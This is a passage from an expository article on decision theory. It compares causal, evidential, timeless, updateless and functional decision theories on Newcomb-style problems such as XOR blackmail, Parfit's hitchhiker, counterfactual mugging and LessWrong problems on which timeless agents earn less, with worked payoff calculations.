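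Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the gap keeps closing for as long as the agent is learning about her own attitudes, however undecided she is, and never reopens. She may still move towards taking one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both looks better and she reverses direction. Whatever her initial inclination, she ends up certain that she will take both. Huttegger makes the change because a careful thinker wouldn't stop reflecting just because two acts looked equally good, if she still thought her choice was evidence about the money.

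The argument depends mainly on the assumption that reflection brings the two theories into agreement, and Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. If the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she can discover by introspection, her act may remain good evidence about what the box contains, and she may take only one box. Huttegger describes such an agent as lacking integrity, meaning that she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. Lewis had objected to the tickle defence because decision theory should also advise agents like this, whose self-knowledge is imperfect. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that applying CDT also requires knowledge many people lack, namely knowledge of causes.

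Yudkowsky's calculator example suggests that an agent could, without any such failing, know all her beliefs and desires but not yet have worked out what they will lead her to do. She would be like the inspector who had examined both calculators but hadn't done the multiplication. Until she works it out, her act is evidence about what a copy of her did. An evidential agent might therefore chew gum because she knows her tastes, and take one box because she doesn't yet know her decision. She would then do as well as a timeless agent on both problems.

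An evidential agent's success can depend on what she already believes about herself, and Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which this goes badly. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, so she would expect it to leave her $900 worse off. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief about herself is correct. If she had started out expecting to take the $100, she would have taken it, because taking the $1 would then have been evidence of a ray. Causal and timeless agents take the $100 whatever they expect of themselves.

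### XOR blackmail

A better test of EDT would include a predictor and would not depend on what the agent knows about herself. Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, in which a researcher writes to an agent that trades stocks, meets both conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it as a story about a house and call it XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

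A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house has termites and she won't pay when she gets the letter, or it has no termites and she will. The letter explains the arrangement. Suppose that 1% of such rumours are true.

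| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers, and they lose $990 more on average.

An evidential agent pays. Once she has the letter, learning that she pays would tell her that the house is sound and she has lost $1,000, while learning that she refuses would tell her that she has lost $1,000,000. Yet before any letter arrived, she would have paid up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. An evidential agent who chose her whole policy at that stage and kept to it would refuse to pay when the letter came.

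A causal agent refuses to pay, because nothing she does now can change whether the house has termites. Whatever probability she gives to the damage, paying costs her another $1,000.

A timeless agent also refuses to pay, provided she follows the steps of her procedure in the right order. She first uses the letter to revise her probability that she has termites. She then supposes each output in turn and recomputes only what is downstream of her computation. The termites are not downstream, so their probability stays the same and paying looks $1,000 worse. If she supposed that she would pay, and only then took the letter into account, she would infer that the house was sound, and would pay for the same reason as an evidential agent. The compact formula for TDT, which uses P(o | do(L = a), s), allows this mistaken reading if *s* includes the letter, so a formal statement of the theory would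 have to rule that reading out. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty in FDT by not updating on the letter at all. Their agent uses it only to identify which output she is choosing, namely her answer to such letters, and compares the expected losses in the last column of the table.

Causal and functional agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent thinks the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, so an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The functional agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen her payment and sent no letter. Both agents lose the same amount of money, so XOR blackmail gives TDT no advantage over CDT.

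The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential agent here. The predictor's letter depends on what she will actually do, so her act is still evidence however well she knows her own inclinations. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows she will pay. The only way to stop her is to make her certain that she will refuse, so that she can't evaluate paying. They cite the philosopher James Joyce, who objects to such rescues because a theory can't take credit for good advice if someone must first work out the right act and convince the agent that she will do it.

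The example also works with a fallible predictor. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of payers and 99% of refusers. Given the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.01% if the agent pays and 50% if she refuses, so an evidential agent still pays. With these sums and a 1% rate of true rumours, she pays as long as the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

An evidentialist can object that the table should count only homeowners who have received a letter, since the agent deciding whether to pay has already received one. Among those homeowners, payers do better. Two-boxers make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, saying that one should compare people who faced equally full boxes. But a homeowner who pays because other payers had no termites is relying on a group that the predictor selected, since he wrote only to those payers whose houses were sound.

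XOR blackmail is also hard to use as proof of dominance. It has a predictor, but the letter may never come, so the problem, like the stock-trading version, isn't decision-determined and falls outside the class on which Gloria is unbeatable.

Repetition removes most of this difficulty. Suppose the homeowner hears a new rumour every year for 50 years, that one in ten is true, and that the predictor plays the same trick each time. Even someone who always refuses has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one letter. An evidential agent still pays whenever she gets a letter, because the $1,000,000 at stake in the current letter outweighs anything she could save on later ones. Over the 50 years she pays about $45,000 on average and has termites as often as her neighbours who refuse.

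### Paying for better news

Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He had one-boxing in mind, and Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that he was right about the theory but chose a poor example. FDT also recommends one box, and a functional agent doesn't do it to get better news. They locate the fault of EDT in one term of its formula. Let K be a full description of everything that an act doesn't influence. Then the expected utility of an act A is:

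EDT: Σ P(K | A) × (expected utility of A if K is true)

CDT: Σ P(K) × (expected utility of A if K is true)

FDT has the same form as CDT, except that K leaves out everything the agent's decision procedure influences, including the predictor's guess. Only an evidential agent changes her beliefs about things she can't influence depending on which act she is considering.

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case without an outside predictor to show that this is a mistake. Kidnappers privately toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will eventually free their prisoner, John, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. After the toss, John goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, with 90% reliability. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will be red however the coin landed. The kidnappers erase his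 memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees red.

If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, seeing a light he rigged in the first, so the light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In a version Isaacs and Levinstein work out in full, his probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. An evidential agent who dreads torture will gladly pay a dollar for the lower probability.

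Paying the dollar doesn't affect the coin, so half of all payers and half of all refusers get tortured. Payers also lose $1.09 on average, because they pay every time they see red and their own rigging makes them see it more often. Isaacs and Levinstein compare them to a migraine sufferer with a service that warns her the day before each attack. She can pay extra for random false warnings, which would make each warning less worrying but wouldn't prevent any headaches. An evidential agent wouldn't buy the false warnings, but she would be glad to learn that she had bought them in the past. John pays now because doing so is evidence that he paid before.

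EDT can also lead people to pay to avoid information for a better reason than John's. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent pays because she knows that she would take both boxes if she saw inside, and that the predictor would have foreseen this. Paying changes her later choice, whereas John gains nothing by paying because he has no later decision that the light could make worse.

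Isaacs and Levinstein think their case is stronger than XOR blackmail because John only has to predict his own behavior, as people ordinarily can. Their case also improves on earlier attempts to show evidential agents losing money. Ian Wells devised a complicated series of bets in which a follower of EDT is certain to end up poorer than a follower of CDT. Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, replied that the two start with different beliefs about what they will do and so don't face the same problem. That reply doesn't work against Isaacs and Levinstein's case, because payers and refusers face the same coin and the same lights.

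Some evidentialists could still deny that John should pay. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once in the two rounds. On that view, his probability of torture is the same whether he pays or not, so EDT recommends keeping his dollar. Most philosophers who work on such problems reject the thesis. Isaacs and Levinstein also avoid the objection by having a second coin decide which round has a bright light and which a dim one, so that John never has the same experience twice. The 86.7% comes from this version. For readers who think that a case with memory loss can't test a theory of rationality, they suggest replacing John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

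John's payoff depends only on luck and on what he does, so his problem is action-determined and therefore decision-determined. On Isaacs and Levinstein's account, a functional agent keeps the dollar, and so does a timeless agent who settles her opinion of the coin before she supposes an output. Unlike XOR blackmail, John's problem is therefore a case inside Yudkowsky's class where TDT earns strictly more than EDT, although CDT again does equally well and nobody outside the cell is predicting anything.

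A more promising response for the evidentialist is to add Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would plausibly stop John from paying, though they distrust the requirement because it rules out every option in some problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that ratification, like the tickle defence, makes an evidential agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that it doesn't stop her from paying the predictor who writes about termites.

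## Choosing after the prediction has been revealed

A homeowner who gets the termite letter learns something about the prediction before she chooses. In other problems, the agent learns exactly what the predictor did. CDT and EDT then usually agree, because the agent's act is no longer evidence about a prediction she already knows, and agents who follow either theory tend to do badly. TDT may do better, but that depends on how a timeless agent uses what she has observed, which the published accounts of the theory don't quite settle.

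### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in a desert and will soon die. A driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. Both are selfish, and he has no way to make her pay once they reach town, but he is very good at spotting lies. In LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his career studying facial expressions.

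The driver can predict her by reading her face, without simulating her. Her decision in town determines both whether she pays and whether she expected to pay when she was in the desert, and she couldn't hide that expectation.

Suppose that surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her and dying is worth nothing. The driver is right with probability *q*, whether she is someone who would pay or someone who would refuse. Before he makes up his mind, she can expect:

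Would pay: q × $999,900

Would refuse: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

Being someone who would pay is better when the driver's accuracy, *q*, is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,900, or about 0.500025. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a payer gets $989,901 on average and a refuser gets $10,000.

A causal agent nevertheless refuses to pay once she is in town, since paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent refuses too. She can already see that she is in town, so paying would bring no further good news about the rescue and would leave her $100 poorer. While still in the desert, either agent would gladly have committed to paying. Without a way to commit, she can't honestly promise the money, and the driver leaves her behind 99% of the time.

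Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hintze's paper on dominance for this result and assume that she is clever enough to foresee that she will refuse to pay. The assumption matters because the driver detects lies. A causal agent who sincerely but wrongly believed she would pay could pass his test, reach town and keep her $100.

### Whether the rescue counts as settled

For a timeless agent in town, L is the output of the computation that decides whether to pay. One arrow runs from L to the payment, and another to what she expected of herself in the desert, then to her face, the driver's decision and the rescue. She knows that the rescue happened, but the procedure requires recomputing everything downstream of L, including the rescue.

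If she treats the rescue as fixed anyway, she ends up with $999,900 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. She refuses, as a causal agent would, so she will probably never get to town.

If she recomputes whether she would have been rescued, refusing looks terrible. According to LessWrong's entry, a timeless agent reasons this way and pays "even without the updateless feature" of later theories, because she concludes that if her computation had returned a refusal, she would have died in the desert. Yudkowsky evidently read his own theory similarly, since in 2009 he listed Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems it solved.

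Yudkowsky and Soares's functional agent treats the rescue as she treated the termite letter, using it only to identify which output she is choosing. She then compares the payoffs she could expect before the driver decided, which were $989,901 for paying and $10,000 for refusing.

There is also an intermediate reading, which keeps to the order of steps that made a timeless agent refuse the termite blackmailer. One can treat the driver's skill on the day like the termites, as something that isn't downstream of L and that she revises her beliefs about before she supposes any output. Let *c* be the probability she gave, before the rescue, to paying in town. Given that a 99% accurate driver rescued her, the chance that he read her correctly is

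0.99c / (0.99c + 0.01(1 − c)).

If *c* is one half, this comes to 99%, and she pays. But if she was sure that she would refuse, she concludes from the rescue that the driver misread her. She then supposes that he would also have misread a decision to pay, and left her to die, so she refuses, as she expected. She pays if *c* is above about 1% and refuses if it is below. In Newcomb's problem, a timeless agent's choice didn't depend on what she expected of herself, which was an advantage over EDT. On this reading, she loses that advantage as soon as she observes something downstream of her own decision.

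If a timeless agent pays the driver, that still does not strengthen the argument that TDT dominates CDT on decision-determined problems. Yudkowsky notes that the real-life case is not purely decision-determined, because the driver also responds to blushes. Even if the driver responded only to the hitchhiker's decision, a hitchhiker who dies in the desert never has to decide whether to pay.

### Two transparent boxes

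The same structure arises, without any danger to life, in a version of Newcomb's problem that Gibbard and Harper described in 1978, in which the subject opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars. In their story, a million people have played, and 1% of them found a million dollars. Of those, 99% left the thousand behind, saying that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of people who took it. Gibbard and Harper thought this irrational, and pointed out that even an evidential agent would take the thousand once she had seen the million. Yudkowsky, who quotes the passage, sides with the people who left the thousand.

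In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put the million in the second box only if he expected the agent to leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem precisely equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. The payoffs support this if the fare is $1,000, because they then differ between the two problems by the same $1,000 in every outcome.

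| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Full box, or rescue; gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| Full box, or rescue; keeps $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Empty box, or no rescue | $1,000 | $0 |

Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains the difference. In one story the money is in plain view, while in the other readers picture a death in the desert, and refusing to pay also means betraying their rescuer. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust, but those include the intuition in favour of paying the driver. Someone who pays because she keeps her promises isn't reasoning as a selfish agent would. Without the promise, the case for giving up the thousand has to rest on the payoffs.

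Those payoffs do favour giving it up, if one reckons them before the prediction. Let *t* be the probability that the agent would take the thousand if she saw the second box empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, a functional agent who sees both boxes full compares:

Leave the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × t × $1,000 = $990,000 + t × $10

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × t × $1,000 = $10,010 + t × $990

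She would take the thousand if it were all she could get, so *t* is 1. Leaving the thousand totals $990,010 and taking it totals $11,000, so she leaves it.

The calculation is strange because the agent can see the million dollars, yet when she supposes that she takes both boxes, she also supposes that the million probably isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor runs, or accurately models, the computation she performs on seeing a full box. If that computation returned "take both", he would probably have left the box empty, and she would then be performing a different computation, the one for an agent who sees an empty box.

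Causal and evidential agents take both boxes, so they usually find the second one empty. An evidential agent would again pay not to see inside. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold that the predictor took into account, because it would put her back in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A functional agent has no use for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of FDT because they hold that a rational agent shouldn't expect free information to make her worse off.

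Changing the predictor's rule makes the functional agent harder to defend. Suppose that he fills the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing that box *empty*. The best policy is to leave the thousand if the second box is empty and take everything if it is full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. Taking the thousand in both cases is worth $11,000. But once in every hundred games the predictor makes a mistake, and an agent with the better policy looks at an empty box and a thousand dollars and goes home with nothing. (The best-known objection to FDT puts a bomb where this agent merely loses a thousand dollars.)

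### Counterfactual mugging

In both of these problems, an agent who gives something up can justify it by saying that she wouldn't otherwise be in her situation. That justification isn't available in a problem that Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, published in March 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money.

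Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Paying is the better policy as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time. After the toss, though, a causal agent sees that paying can't change the coin, and an evidential agent sees that it would be no sign of having won. Both refuse.

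The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined, but the steps that can save the hitchhiker seem to give an answer here too. L determines whether the agent pays on tails and what she would have received on heads, but not how the coin lands. Once she has updated on tails, recomputing everything downstream of L doesn't make heads possible again. Paying then costs her $100 and brings her nothing, so she refuses. The hitchhiker's rescue, by contrast, was downstream of L, so recomputing it on the supposition of a refusal could undo it. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that he had no general theory on which an agent would pay in Nesov's problem.

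LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* draws a related distinction between "all-upside" problems, where the updateless choice benefits the agent in its current situation, and "mixed-upside" problems, where it benefits the agent's other possible selves. It counts Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside, and counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside. Hintze's curious benefactor appears to be the same problem as counterfactual mugging.

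Repeating the problem can change what TDT recommends. LessWrong Wiki reports Yudkowsky's argument that an agent who expects the predictor to return should pay, because this raises her chance of winning $10,000 in a later round. If she performs the same computation each time he asks, her answer now determines her answer in every later round, and each of those rounds is worth $4,950 on average to a payer. She should pay if she expects more than about 0.02 further rounds, so a 3% chance of one more is enough. According to the wiki, CDT would agree, but this is true only if the predictor bases his predictions on her past answers. If he predicts each answer without using them, a causal agent has no reason to pay, however often he returns.

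According to LessWrong, Nesov himself noticed that one could read the slogan "rationalists should win", popular on the site, as advice to keep the $100. An agent who has already lost the toss does end up richer if she keeps it.

The mugging also feels like a trick, which may be why people resist it. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant prefers an example with cards, described on LessWrong. A player receives a high or a low card, with equal chances, and may show it. Her opponent then states the probability *p* that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. With a low card, she is tempted to show it and lose nothing. But if the opponent knows that she always shows low cards, he will infer that any hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, *p* stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game. When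 she hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents for the sake of a hand she wasn't dealt, just as someone who pays the mugger gives up $100 for the sake of a toss she didn't win, but hiding the card seems like ordinary good play.

### Choosing without updating

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) set out the theory that became updateless decision theory. In it, a decision algorithm S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensations, and returns an output Y. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that runs S as a subroutine. For each possible output, S considers how each program would run if S returned that output on input X, including any parts of the program that run something logically equivalent to S. It then chooses the output that leads to the best results overall.

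In TDT, an agent who has learned that the coin landed tails rules out heads. Dai's algorithm never rules out possibilities this way, and instead uses X to find where its output makes a difference. Programs that never call S with input X, and don't otherwise depend on S's output for X, run identically whatever S returns, so the algorithm can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero.

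Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which an agent with decision algorithm S starts with $100. If S pays on tails, the agent ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, she ends with $100 either way. The heads case includes no request for money, but its payout depends on a prediction of what S would return on tails. S therefore has to include the heads case in its calculation, and it pays.

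An algorithm that never updates can still behave as if it learns. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S sees the colours so far and states the probability that the next ball is red. It gets a logarithmic score, which rewards putting a high probability on the colour that comes up. The best rule is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two. These are the probabilities an agent would reach by updating.

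It is possible to say when the two approaches must agree. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation *x*. Its expected utility is

EU(π) = Σ P(x | π) × E(U | x, π),

where the sum runs over the observations. Suppose that the policy has no effect on which observation the agent gets, and that her payoff after each observation depends only on what she does after that one. The sum then splits into separate terms, and she can find the best policy by updating on whatever she sees and choosing the best action from there. The urn meets both conditions. Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't, because her policy affects whether she ever sees the town. Nor does counterfactual mugging, where the payoff on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

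Dai's first version chose one output at a time, for the input that S had received. This can fail when several outputs must be coordinated. Suppose someone copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and pays both of them $10 if one says "A" and the other says "B". Neither copy can tell which answer is better without knowing what the other will say. If each expects the other to reason as it does, they may both say "A" and get nothing. In February 2010, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published a revised version, UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy instead. Both copies can then work out the same policy, such as "say A if you are copy 1 and B if you are copy 2", and each follows its own part. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate FDT with policies, though they say this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

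### The claim that UDT dominates TDT

The argument that UDT dominates TDT has the same form as the argument that TDT dominates CDT, but it compares policies instead of choices and covers a wider class of problems. Yudkowsky, in *Updateless decision theories*, says that a problem is fair to a TDT agent who updates if her payoff depends only on what she does given the observations she actually gets. A problem is fair to an updateless agent even if her payoff also depends on what she would do given observations she never gets. The wider class includes counterfactual mugging, the transparent boxes, and Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who responds only to the agent's decision.

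Gloria's counterpart for this class of problems knows what every policy is worth and picks the best. If UDT always chooses as she does, it never earns less than TDT, and in counterfactual mugging it earns $4,950 more.

The table gives expected payoffs calculated before the prediction is made. The predictor in the mugging is perfect, the others are right 99% of the time, and the hitchhiker's fare is $100.

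| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $10,000 | $10,000 | $989,901 if she recomputes the rescue, $10,000 if she holds it fixed | $989,901 |
| Transparent boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 if she recomputes the contents, $11,000 if she holds them fixed | $990,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $0 | $0 | $4,950 |

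On the more generous reading of TDT, the mugging is the only problem in the table where UDT does better, so the case that UDT strictly dominates TDT depends on whether such problems belong in the class. A supporter of TDT can argue for excluding them because the agent's decision determines whether a transparent box is full but doesn't affect the coin. This difference is real and marks where TDT stops working, but it doesn't explain why problems beyond that point should count as unfair.

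The wider class also contains problems in which paying the mugger is a mistake. Suppose that a second predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who wouldn't pay the first one. If an agent will meet either the mugger, with probability *m*, or the second predictor, with probability *n*, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 × *m* and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × *n*. UDT therefore recommends paying only if, before she met either predictor, the agent thought she was more than about twice as likely to meet the mugger as the second predictor.

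### The case for updating

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post by a LessWrong contributor who would pay, raises the question of where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from once the agent has seen the coin land tails. They can't be her present degrees of belief, because she is certain of tails.

One answer is that the probabilities measure how much the agent cares about each way the world might have gone. Dai's formulation suggests this, since it treats the probabilities of the different programs as part of the algorithm's preferences. But then someone who refuses to pay because she cares only about what can still happen to her isn't making a mistake, since she just has different preferences. It would be odd for a theory of rational choice to require her to care about particular things.

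A supporter of UDT might respond with a symmetrical mugging, in which refusing can't be a matter of luck. However the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and he gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who always pay make $9,900 for certain, and agents who always refuse make nothing. This is a good argument against a causal agent, who refuses either way, but it is less effective against the other theories. An evidential agent may well take her paying on tails as evidence that she would have paid on heads. A timeless agent who sees that the two requests call for the same reasoning can treat her answers as outputs of one computation. Both would then pay, even though they have updated on the coin.

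Another defence of paying appeals to commitment. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that everyone make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The essay doesn't define that phrase precisely. A causal agent has a reason to make such a commitment for coins not yet tossed, provided that the commitment influences later predictions. She has no reason to extend it to a coin that has already landed tails. Someone who first hears about the mugging when the predictor asks for her money has made no such commitment, but under UDT she should still pay.

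An agent who chooses from the standpoint she held before observing anything also has to know what that standpoint included. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with an odd digit in place of tails, and the agent has just worked out that the digit is odd. She should refuse to pay if her original standpoint included all of arithmetic, because the digit was then certain to be odd, but she should pay if it left the digit open. UDT has no rule for how much mathematics an agent should treat as unknown.

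Some philosophers see no conflict between the approaches, because CDT and EDT identify the best act for someone who has seen the coin, UDT identifies the best policy for someone who hasn't, and both answers can be right. Recent defenders of UDT reject this compromise by restricting which problems an agent can be put into. They treat a problem as a process that runs a decision procedure on one or more observations and returns a payoff, and they require the agent's beliefs to match the frequencies that result when that procedure runs. The smoking lesion fails this test for causal agents, because they all smoke and the correlation disappears. The transparent boxes pass, because any procedure can be put into that problem, even if some hardly ever see a full box. If procedures are judged by their average payoff on problems that pass, the one that follows the best policy ranks highest, and the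 agent who has seen tails should pay.

This favours UDT mainly because it is made from the viewpoint of someone designing an agent. A person who has lost the toss and wants advice about her $100 can reasonably say that she isn't asking what does best on average over all tosses. UDT's defenders reply that an agent consists of many decisions serving a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set the agent who sees tails against the one who would have seen heads. But someone who refuses to pay disputes that the two share a purpose.

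The same approach also shows a drawback of UDT, which is that an updateless agent needs her original probabilities as well as her current beliefs. Causal and evidential agents can choose using only their current beliefs. Suppose the mugger's coin lands heads with probability *h*. Paying is the better policy if *h* × $10,000 is more than (1 − *h*) × $100, which is true when *h* is above about 1%. An updateless agent therefore still needs *h* after the coin has landed tails, whereas an agent who updates does not. If the updateless agent thinks the coin is fair when it really lands heads only 0.5% of the time, her policy of paying loses $49.50 on average. A timeless agent with the same false belief loses nothing, because she refuses to pay once she sees tails.

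## Problems on which the timeless procedure earns less

UDT does better than TDT on counterfactual mugging, but CDT doesn't, because it earns nothing there either. The claim that TDT dominates CDT on decision-determined problems would be false if a causal agent earned more than a timeless one on any problem in that class. Contributors to LessWrong have proposed several such problems.

### A predictor who never studies the player

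*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post, makes one change to Newcomb's problem. Before the player enters, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, instead of examining the player. He fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty if she takes both. He explains this to every player.

A timeless player performs the same computation as the simulated agent, so a single logical node determines both choices. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so she takes one. The simulated agent also took only the opaque box, so that box is full. A causal player takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. An evidential player who can follow the reasoning knows that the opaque box is full and also takes both. The timeless player earns only $1,000 less than they do, but if the predictor put just under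 $1,000,000 in the clear box, the causal player would earn almost twice as much as the timeless one.

Yudkowsky's restriction excludes a predictor who leaves the opaque box empty for anyone running TDT, because a timeless agent who takes both boxes then gets less than anyone else who takes both. The restriction allows a predictor who instead simulates a timeless agent, because everyone who takes one box then gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. Gloria, who knows what each choice pays, would take both. The timeless agent takes only one, so the premise that a timeless agent chooses as Gloria does is false here.

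A supporter of TDT can reply that "everyone who takes both" includes no timeless agents, while Yudkowsky's definition also covers kinds of agent who have never made a given choice. The supporter will say that if a timeless agent had taken both boxes, the simulated agent would have too, and the timeless agent would have left with $1,000. Taking both is then worth less to her than to other people, so the problem falls outside the class.

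However, this reply relies on TDT's own view of what would have happened. Suppose a timeless player decides to take one box, but her hand slips and she picks up both. Nothing went wrong in the simulation, so she leaves with $1,001,000, and a causal decision theorist will say that this is what taking both boxes is worth to her. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, two-boxers usually leave with $1,000, so both sides can agree on what two-boxers earn. In this version, nobody takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. One can exclude the problem only by accepting the kind of counterfactual that causal decision theorists reject.

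### Variants of TDT

Several commenters on the post defended TDT in another way. One imagined TDT-prime, which differs from TDT only trivially, but enough for an agent using it to know that the simulated agent is someone else. TDT-prime takes both boxes here and one box in Newcomb's problem. On this view, the timeless agent earns less because she happens to be the one simulated, not because she reasons badly. Another commenter argued that the players have different information, since every other player knows she isn't the simulated agent and a timeless player can't be sure.

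But if small differences are enough to separate two timeless agents, they may also stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, one contributor fears a population of "CliqueBots" that cooperate only with their exact clones. Another answers with two programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a code comment giving the program's name. The predictor has simulated Alice. Bob can see that the simulated Alice was reading about a simulation of herself, whereas he is reading about a simulation of someone else, so his situation differs from hers and he can take both boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma between them, each sees an opponent whose code differs by one comment, so their situations mirror each other and they can cooperate.

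This may preserve cooperation, but TDT still doesn't dominate causal decision theory. Alice earns $1,000 less than a causal agent when the predictor simulates Alice, and the predictor can create the same shortfall for any other version of TDT by simulating that version instead.

Another question in the post is whether a timeless agent who expected such a problem would want to turn herself into a causal agent. That depends on whether the simulated agent gets the same opportunity. If the simulation begins when the agent is presented with the boxes, the player's earlier decision to rewrite herself has no effect on it. She then gains $1,000 by becoming someone who takes both boxes, so she has a reason to abandon TDT temporarily. If the simulated agent can rewrite herself too, they both end up taking two boxes, and the player gets only $1,000 in total.

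### Ten boxes

The timeless agent loses far more in the post's second problem. There are ten numbered boxes, and each player may take one. The predictor has simulated a timeless agent many times to find out how likely she is to choose each box. He puts $1,000,000 in the box she is least likely to choose, or in the lowest-numbered one if several are tied.

The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 10%. A timeless player's chance of winning equals that smallest probability. Her best option is to choose each box with a 10% chance, which gives her $100,000 on average. The boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and any other player who works this out can take it. With a thousand boxes, the timeless player would expect only $1,000.

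TDT doesn't dominate CDT here even in the looser sense, which requires TDT to do well wherever CDT does. By most standards, an agent that earns $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available has done well, but one that earns a tenth of what was available hasn't.

If the predictor simulated each player individually, nobody could have more than a 10% chance, and choosing at random would be the best anyone could do. If he always simulated causal agents, they would be the ones limited to 10%. A comment on *Identity and quining in UDT* treats such problems as proof that every decision algorithm must lose on some problem, and concludes that a good algorithm shouldn't have to win on all of them. That conclusion is sensible, but it means giving up the claim of strict dominance unless there is a principled way to exclude these problems.

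### A coin toss between the two theories

Another version, from the discussion of the post, addresses the possible objection that simulating only timeless agents is unfair to TDT. This version treats the two theories alike. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a causal agent if it lands heads and a timeless agent if it lands tails. He fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box.

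A timeless player takes one box, which is full half the time, and expects $500,000. A causal player takes both and expects $501,000. (The comment that introduced this version gives $500,500, which counts only half of the $1,000.) The table shows what both players would earn if either kind of agent behaved differently.

| | Causal agents take one box | Causal agents take both |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless agents take one box | $1,000,000 each | Timeless $500,000, causal $501,000 |
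| Timeless agents take both | Timeless $501,000, causal $500,000 | $1,000 each |

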